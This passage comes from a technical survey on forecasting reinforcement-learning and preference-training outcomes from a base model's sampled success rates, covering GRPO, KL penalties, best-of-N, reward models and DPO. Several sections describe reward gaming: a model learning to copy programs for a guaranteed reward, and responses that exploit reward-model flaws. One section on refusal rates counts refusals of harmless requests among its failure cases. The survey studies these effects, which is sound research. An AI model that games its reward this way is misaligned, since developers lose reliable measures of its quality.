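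In the version used for the proof, the best response starts with a probability of 1/6, and the second best earns only slightly less reward. To get within 0.0001 of the highest possible reward and stay there, the model must first go through a stage where it gives the best response less than once in 10 billion samples. Average reward loses very little at that stage because the second-best response earns 0.9997. The collapse is serious only if the small difference in reward reflects something the developer cares about, or if the developer plans to draw many samples and keep the best.

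A KL penalty with a fixed reference model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty averages over the trained model's own samples, so a response the model has stopped producing barely affects it. If the model drops a response with a reference probability of 1/6 and keeps the others in proportion, the KL divergence is only ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats. A strong penalty would keep the model from drifting so far, but it would also prevent most of the improvement. In the example with 102 responses, the ideal solution under Huang and colleagues' strong penalty raises the best response's probability only from about 6 to 10 percent. A penalty weak enough to allow a nearly perfect final model is too weak to prevent the collapse.

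Huang and colleagues instead keep the penalty strong and periodically replace the reference model with the current one, so that small, safe improvements accumulate over many stages. If every stage reached its ideal solution, the best response would become about 17 percent more likely relative to the second best at each stage, and the average reward would pass 0.99 after about 30 stages. In their experiment, which used exact gradients, passing 0.99 took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps and 520 steps with a reset every 10. It took 7,364 steps with a fixed reference model and a weak penalty.

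Huang and colleagues prove that if every stage comes close enough to its ideal solution, then on most prompts the model gives the best responses at least half as often as the base model did throughout training. Their guarantees for complete algorithms assume a simplified model with fixed features and treat each response as a single unit. ProRL and DeepSeek-R1 already reset their reference models during training. Online DPO usually doesn't, so Huang and colleagues expect it to be vulnerable to the same collapse.

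A similar pattern appears in a real language model. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow programs, with a reward equal to the speedup for correct programs and zero for incorrect ones. Before training, 74.4 percent of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster. Under GRPO, the model learned to copy the original program, which reliably earns a reward of 1. More than 98 percent of its programs were then correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a speedup of 0.98, which is no improvement.

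Ramasubramanian and colleagues' own method, TailRL, gives more weight to rare high rewards. For each reward level, it divides one unit of credit equally among the responses in the group that exceed that level, so a response gets all the credit for the levels that only it exceeds. With the same number of training samples, the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a speedup of 7.7, but a smaller share of the programs was correct.

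### Losing prompts with rare successes

If a judge only accepts or rejects responses, there are no partly rewarded responses for training to reinforce in place of successful ones. Exact updates on a single prompt would then never lower the model's probability of success on that prompt. In practice, this probability can still fall because updates are estimated from small groups of sampled responses, and training on one prompt also changes the model's responses to others.

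Zhou argues that this combination can make a model lose a correct solution that the base model rarely produces, before training has reinforced it often enough. Groups without a success do not help preserve the solution, and updates from easier prompts make the model's output less varied overall.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with groups of eight and examined its results on 3,000 mathematics prompts. On "boundary" prompts, which the model solved with a probability between about 0.002 and 0.1 before training, pass@256 fell by an average of 39 percentage points across three runs. The trained models failed on an average of 654 boundary prompts that the base model had solved.

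To prevent these losses, Zhou used the eight-sample screen described earlier. Prompts with at least one success got ordinary GRPO training, and the rest got only a penalty for drifting from the base model. This reduced the number of lost boundary prompts from 654 to 91. On the Omni-MATH test, the method beat ordinary GRPO by 3.9 points at pass@1 and 4.7 points at pass@256. It also beat the base model by 3.9 points at pass@256.

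Zhou also compared several simpler remedies, using one run for each. The last column gives the change in pass@256 on boundary prompts relative to the base model, in percentage points:

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Boundary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| KL penalty on all prompts | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| Leaving out prompts with no success in eight samples | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
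| Penalizing drift on those prompts | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |

Leaving out the difficult prompts avoided more than two thirds of the loss. This suggests that much of the loss came from training on those prompts, perhaps from the occasional group that contained a success, and not only from updates on easier prompts.

Zhou's absolute numbers should be read with caution. Zhou reports 201 lost prompts overall but 654 among boundary prompts alone, so the two counts must cover different sets. Zhou's average GRPO scores on Omni-MATH also match, to the decimal, those that Yue and colleagues published for the same base model, which is surprising for three new training runs. Independent replication would make the evidence much stronger.

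### Reinforcing a wrong method

Training can also strengthen the wrong way of producing successes, even when successes are plentiful. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove this for a simplified model that combines fixed skills and learns only from successful responses. In their example, the prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The response 1, 1 is always correct, 2, 2 is correct only if the prompt is 1, and any mixture of digits is wrong.

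Suppose the model writes 1 with probability s at each step, regardless of the prompt. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability s, because the second digit must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2, because the second digit must also be 2 and the prompt must be 1. Training reinforces whichever first digit leads to success more often, and the two success rates are equal at s = 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, a model that starts with s above 1/3 reaches 100 percent success, while one that starts with s below 1/3 ends up at 50 percent.

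A model with a higher initial success rate can end training with a lower one. A model with s = 0.2 starts at 36 percent success and ends at 50, while a model with s = 0.4 starts at 34 percent and ends at 100. Pass@8 ranks them correctly, at 64 and 87 percent, because it depends more on the harder prompt, where the first model succeeds only 4 percent of the time and the second 16 percent.

The example deliberately prevents the model from choosing its digits according to the prompt, so the model cannot learn to use one method for some prompts and the other for the rest. A real language model could learn to do this, which might let it escape the worse solution. Still, the example shows why a developer should check both how often the base model succeeds and which methods it uses when it does.

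### What a forecast needs besides the starting probability

The same starting probability can lead to success or failure, depending on the budget, the group size and the algorithm. Zhou's training schedule, for example, used 1,000 updates of 256 prompts each, with a group of eight responses per prompt, or 256,000 groups in total. If a behavior had a probability of 0.0001 per response on every prompt, about 205 groups would be expected to include it. If it had that probability on only one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the others, the expected number would be about 0.2.

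Successes on different prompts also add up only if they teach the same skill. In the puzzle world, switching tools on one obstacle helped the model with the others. If 1,000 mathematics problems each needed a different trick, most of those tricks would not appear in any of the 205 successes.

The algorithm affects how much a model learns from each success. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prepared models that found the shortest path through text mazes at rates from about 1 percent down to 0.01 percent. They then trained each model with several algorithms, using groups of 16 and partial credit for getting closer to the goal. GRPO and TailRL both learned well from the higher starting rates. At lower rates, GRPO's result depended on the random seed, and at the lowest rates it did not learn reliably. TailRL learned even from a starting rate of 0.01 percent.

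## Do the findings hold when people or a reward model judge the responses?

The strongest evidence that a measurement can predict the results of training comes from math problems with automatically checked answers. Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 ranks fine-tuned models well, but they used only GRPO on such problems and note that DPO and other algorithms remain untested. The programming and chess experiments also used automatic checks. Preference training usually relies on people's judgments or on a reward model that imitates them, and few studies have tested predictions in that setting.

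### Graded and disputed quality

Explanations vary in clarity, whereas a mathematical answer is either right or wrong, so the success probability p(x) for an explanation depends on the minimum rating the developer counts as success. Suppose people rate responses from 0 to 10. They always give model A's responses a 6, and they give model B's a 4 nine times in ten and a 9 otherwise. If success means a rating of at least 5, p(x) is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. If it means at least 8, p(x) is 0 for A and still 0.1 for B.

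A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by keeping all the ratings and calculating the expected best rating among N samples. For a single sample, this is 6 for A and 4.5 for B. For eight samples, it is still 6 for A but about 6.8 for B. With ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1,

E[best of N] = ∫₀¹ P(at least one of N responses is rated t or higher) dt,

which is the average of pass@N over all possible thresholds. To estimate it from n samples, sort the ratings from the lowest, r₁, to the highest, r_n, and compute

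Σ rᵢ × C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N), summed from i = N to n.

The fraction is the share of all sets of N responses in which rᵢ is the highest rating. If every rating is 0 or 1, this is the standard pass@k estimate.

Reward model scores are harder to compare across prompts than ratings. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 2 could be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Defining success as scoring higher than a fixed reference response to the same prompt avoids this problem.

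People also disagree about which responses are good. Suppose half of all readers want short answers, the other half want long ones, and a model always writes short ones. A random reader accepts a response with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one of eight responses is accepted is 99.6 percent if a new random reader judges each response, but 50 percent if one reader judges all eight. The usual pass@8 formula gives the higher number, which is a poor measure of whether the model can satisfy a particular user.

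Training a reward model on pooled comparisons hides disagreement among readers. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues about preferences that depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging. If the pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average chance of winning a comparison, not by their average value to readers. An answer that 60 percent of readers slightly prefer and 40 percent find useless can therefore get a higher reward than an alternative that everyone likes.

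### False acceptances of rare behavior

The judge's errors distort the estimate most when the desired behavior is rare. Suppose p(x) is 0.0001, and the judge accepts every good response but also 0.1 percent of the bad ones. Out of a million responses, it then accepts about 100 good ones and 1,000 bad ones. About ten of every eleven accepted responses are bad, and the measured rate is 0.0011, eleven times too high. Drawing more samples reduces the uncertainty around this measured rate but doesn't correct it.

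In principle, a developer can correct for known error rates with

p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b),

where m is the measured acceptance rate, a is the share of bad responses the judge accepts, and b is the share of good responses it rejects. But small errors in a have large effects here. If the developer believes that a is 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the corrected estimate doubles to 0.0002, and if the developer believes it is 0.0011, the estimate falls to zero. Measuring a precisely enough to estimate p with a standard error of 50 percent would take about 400,000 responses already known to be bad.

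Rechecking the accepted responses takes much less work. The judge accepts about 110 of 100,000 responses, so a careful person can read them all and find the 10 or so good ones. This works only if the judge rarely rejects good responses. Having the same judge recheck them may not help, because it may repeat its mistakes.

Training with this judge would also reinforce the responses it wrongly accepts. The ideal solution keeps accepted responses in their original proportions, so a model whose responses were always accepted would show the desired behavior only about 9 percent of the time.

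### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

The highest reward among N sampled responses (best-of-N) is an imperfect forecast of what RLHF could reach, because choosing the highest reward also favors responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size, both normally distributed. On average, half of the winner's advantage in reward is then error. Now suppose that one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a reward of 10, although its quality is −3. The average response has a reward and a quality of about zero:

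| N | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Winner's average reward | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −1.1 |

A developer who looked only at the reward would predict a large improvement from the larger sample, even though the selected responses had become worse than average.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, tested best-of-N with up to 2,048 samples. Summaries selected by ROUGE, an older automatic measure of summary quality, were worse than those selected by a reward model, and their quality started declining at a much smaller N. People rated best-of-N and PPO responses similarly when their average reward was equal. This supports using best-of-N to preview the quality that comes with a given reward, but it doesn't show how much reward a training run will reach.

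A reward model's scores can be a misleading measure of the responses it selects. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models on 1,000 prompts, with N up to 405, and uses a separate reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. All three reward models gave their own selections higher scores as N grew. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave the highest scores, but the stand-in scored its selections lowest.

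Training can also move further from the starting model than best-of-N does. The study uses the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N for the KL divergence of best-of-N, which gives about 5 nats for N = 405. Matching a training run that moves 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

The reward model may be less accurate at such distances. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model's preferences with those of a stronger one throughout RLHF. The two models agreed in 75.9 percent of comparisons for responses in which every token was plausible given the weaker model's training data, but in only 58.1 percent for other responses. Those other responses became more common as training continued, so a flaw that rarely affects best-of-16 could matter much more later in training.

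### Tests with RLHF

Best-of-N depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but the speed of RLHF training also depends on how much the rewards differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, but can make RLHF arbitrarily slow if it gives almost equal rewards to the responses the model being trained is likely to produce.

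The paper tests this by training Pythia-2.8B with six reward models, using a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward. The table shows how well measurements taken before training correlated with the rise in true reward after one pass over the prompts:

| Measured before training | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of rewards across the starting model's responses | 0.83 | 0.71 |
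| Accuracy on the starting model's responses | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on responses from other sources | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Six reward models are too few to estimate correlations precisely, and one of them was deliberately built to be accurate with a low variance. The variance is still useful because a developer can measure it with samples from the starting model. The developer has to measure it again for each starting model, since the best reward model differed between starting models.

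*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with PPO more directly, using the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model for both. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on other tasks. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, the benchmark helped identify the weakest ones, but the decent and good ones all led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in PPO because they were built from a different model family than the model being trained. A reward model that works well for best-of-N can therefore be a poor choice for training.

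*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) used real human preferences as the outcome and found a correlation of 0.77 between its reward model measurements and performance after RLHF. Like RewardBench 2, it helps developers choose a reward model but doesn't test whether estimates from base models can identify which base model to train.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, do forecast changes in behavior from a model's own samples. They predict what will happen if a developer replaces one reward model with another:

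1. Sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from the current model.
2. Score each response with both reward models and take the difference.
3. For each prompt, calculate the covariance between that difference and a feature of the response, such as its number of list markers. Average over prompts.
4. Multiply by a constant that reflects how far training moves the model.

For a behavior that a response either shows or doesn't, the covariance is q(1 − q) × A, where q is the current rate of the behavior and A is how much more the new reward model raises the scores of responses that show it than of those that don't. With A = 1, the covariance is 0.21 for a behavior at 30 percent and 0.0001 for one at 0.01 percent. As in Geodesic's toy models, a rare behavior changes slowly at first even if the reward strongly favors it.

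Wang and colleagues altered a reward model in eight ways to favor or discourage headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with each altered reward model and with a control, for 54 runs. They excluded two of the altered reward models under a rule set in advance, because responses grew out of control.

For the other six, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes where they agreed on direction across every version of the model. They explained 82 percent of the variation in the size of changes to headers, lists and length, although the researchers had fitted the constant in step 4 to these same runs. With that constant unchanged, forecasts for three newly substituted reward models explained 66 percent.

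Forecasts of quality were less reliable. The researchers used the same method to predict the gap between the reward used in training and a "gold" reward from stronger judges. The predicted ranking of the six altered reward models correlated at 0.94 with the observed ranking after 20 to 30 steps, but at −0.77 after 160 to 200 steps. For the three substituted reward models, the predicted order held throughout.

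Most of these runs started from models that had been through 600 steps of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis of 13 earlier runs from a fine-tuned model, the forecasts ranked changes in the gap almost perfectly, but their correlation with gold reward was only 0.28 to 0.51. The researchers already knew the outcomes of those runs when they designed the analysis.

*PoEM* (2026) previews training in a different way, by combining models already trained on other rewards to approximate the effect of training on a new one. The approximation is reliable only if the earlier rewards moved the model in similar directions, and the experiments used the same training prompts throughout.

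### Tests with DPO

For DPO, an obvious measurement is whether the reference model gives preferred responses a higher likelihood than rejected ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) found that the reference model's ranking largely determines how the trained model ranks the same pairs. In a run with Pythia-2.8B, training had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ranked pairs when held-out loss was lowest.

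They explain this with an exact condition. If the reference model makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the preferred one, DPO corrects the order only when the loss for that pair falls to

−ln σ(βc)

or below. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.31 if c = 10, and to 0.007 if c = 50. Length alone can produce a gap of 50 nats, for instance if the preferred response has 250 more tokens that each add 0.2 nats.

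However, ranking responses correctly does not guarantee writing good ones, because a model can rank the better of two existing answers higher and still rarely write anything like it. Early in training, the model's ranking accuracy rose together with its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its responses to a baseline's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

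*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures the same kind of agreement with preference data and finds it higher in larger and instruction-tuned models. The experiments cover one model family, and a difference between models of different sizes is only weak evidence that the measure could predict DPO results.

Measurements of the starting model also miss the effect of the preference data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) ran DPO on one fine-tuned model with many datasets. The difference in quality between preferred and rejected responses strongly predicted the results, up to a point beyond which increasing it didn't help. Because the starting model was the same each time, its success probability could not have predicted the differences in results.

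Small differences between fine-tuned models can also grow after preference training. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate improved two models' scores moderately when measured before preference training, and by about 5 and 6 percentage points when measured after it. The scores before preference training therefore understated the benefit.

A forecast for RLHF may not apply to DPO, even with the same starting model and preferences. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent people's preferences but the language model cannot represent the ideal solution. They also prove that DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the language model can represent the ideal solution but the reward model cannot represent people's preferences.

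### Tone, refusal and admitting uncertainty

A model can probably produce a warmer tone much more easily than it can solve a difficult math problem. A few dozen samples may be enough to estimate how often the tone appears, and success on one prompt is likely to help on others. Deciding how warm a response should be is harder, because people disagree and a reward model may give higher scores to exaggerated warmth.

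Refusals are also easy to produce, but whether one is desirable depends on the request. If a model refuses 20 percent of all requests, harmful or not, its success probability is 0.2 on harmful requests and 0.8 on harmless ones. If training raises the refusal rate to 90 percent for both kinds of request, these become 0.9 and 0.1. A developer therefore has to estimate both probabilities. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that an open-weight language model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

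To rate admissions of uncertainty, the judge also needs to know whether the model can reliably answer the question. "I don't know" is a good response to a question the model would get wrong, but not to one it can answer reliably. The developer can estimate this reliability by first sampling the model's answers and measuring their accuracy.

Whether training then makes the model admit ignorance more often depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and an admission of ignorance 0. On a question the model gets right 30 percent of the time, guessing scores −0.4 on average, so training favors admitting ignorance. If wrong answers also score 0, guessing averages 0.3, and training will discourage admitting ignorance even if the model often did so at the start.

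### What should carry over from mathematics

The probability calculations apply to any reliable judge that accepts or rejects responses, including a person. These calculations include pass@k, the upper bound on p(x) after a series of failures, and the chance that a group contains a success. We can also safely assume that a behavior missing from all the training data will receive no direct reinforcement.

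With graded rewards, however, a group of responses that all lack the desired behavior can still change the model. If none of eight responses admits ignorance, a reward model will probably give them different scores, and the longest or most confident one might score highest. Training would then move the model towards long or confident answers before the desired behavior appeared.

Pass@64 might rank starting models as well for RLHF or DPO as it does for mathematics with GRPO, but this is a guess. It is more plausible for on-policy RLHF with a clear threshold for success than for DPO on responses from other sources. The number of successful groups needed to learn a behavior could also differ considerably, because one change in tone may work on thousands of prompts, while a mathematical trick may solve only a few.

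An experiment by Clay and colleagues could be adapted to test this. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned models to make an exact string more likely or to suppress it almost completely, to isolate the effect of its starting probability. Researchers could do the same with a tone or an admission of ignorance, then train each version with RLHF and DPO and have people judge the results.
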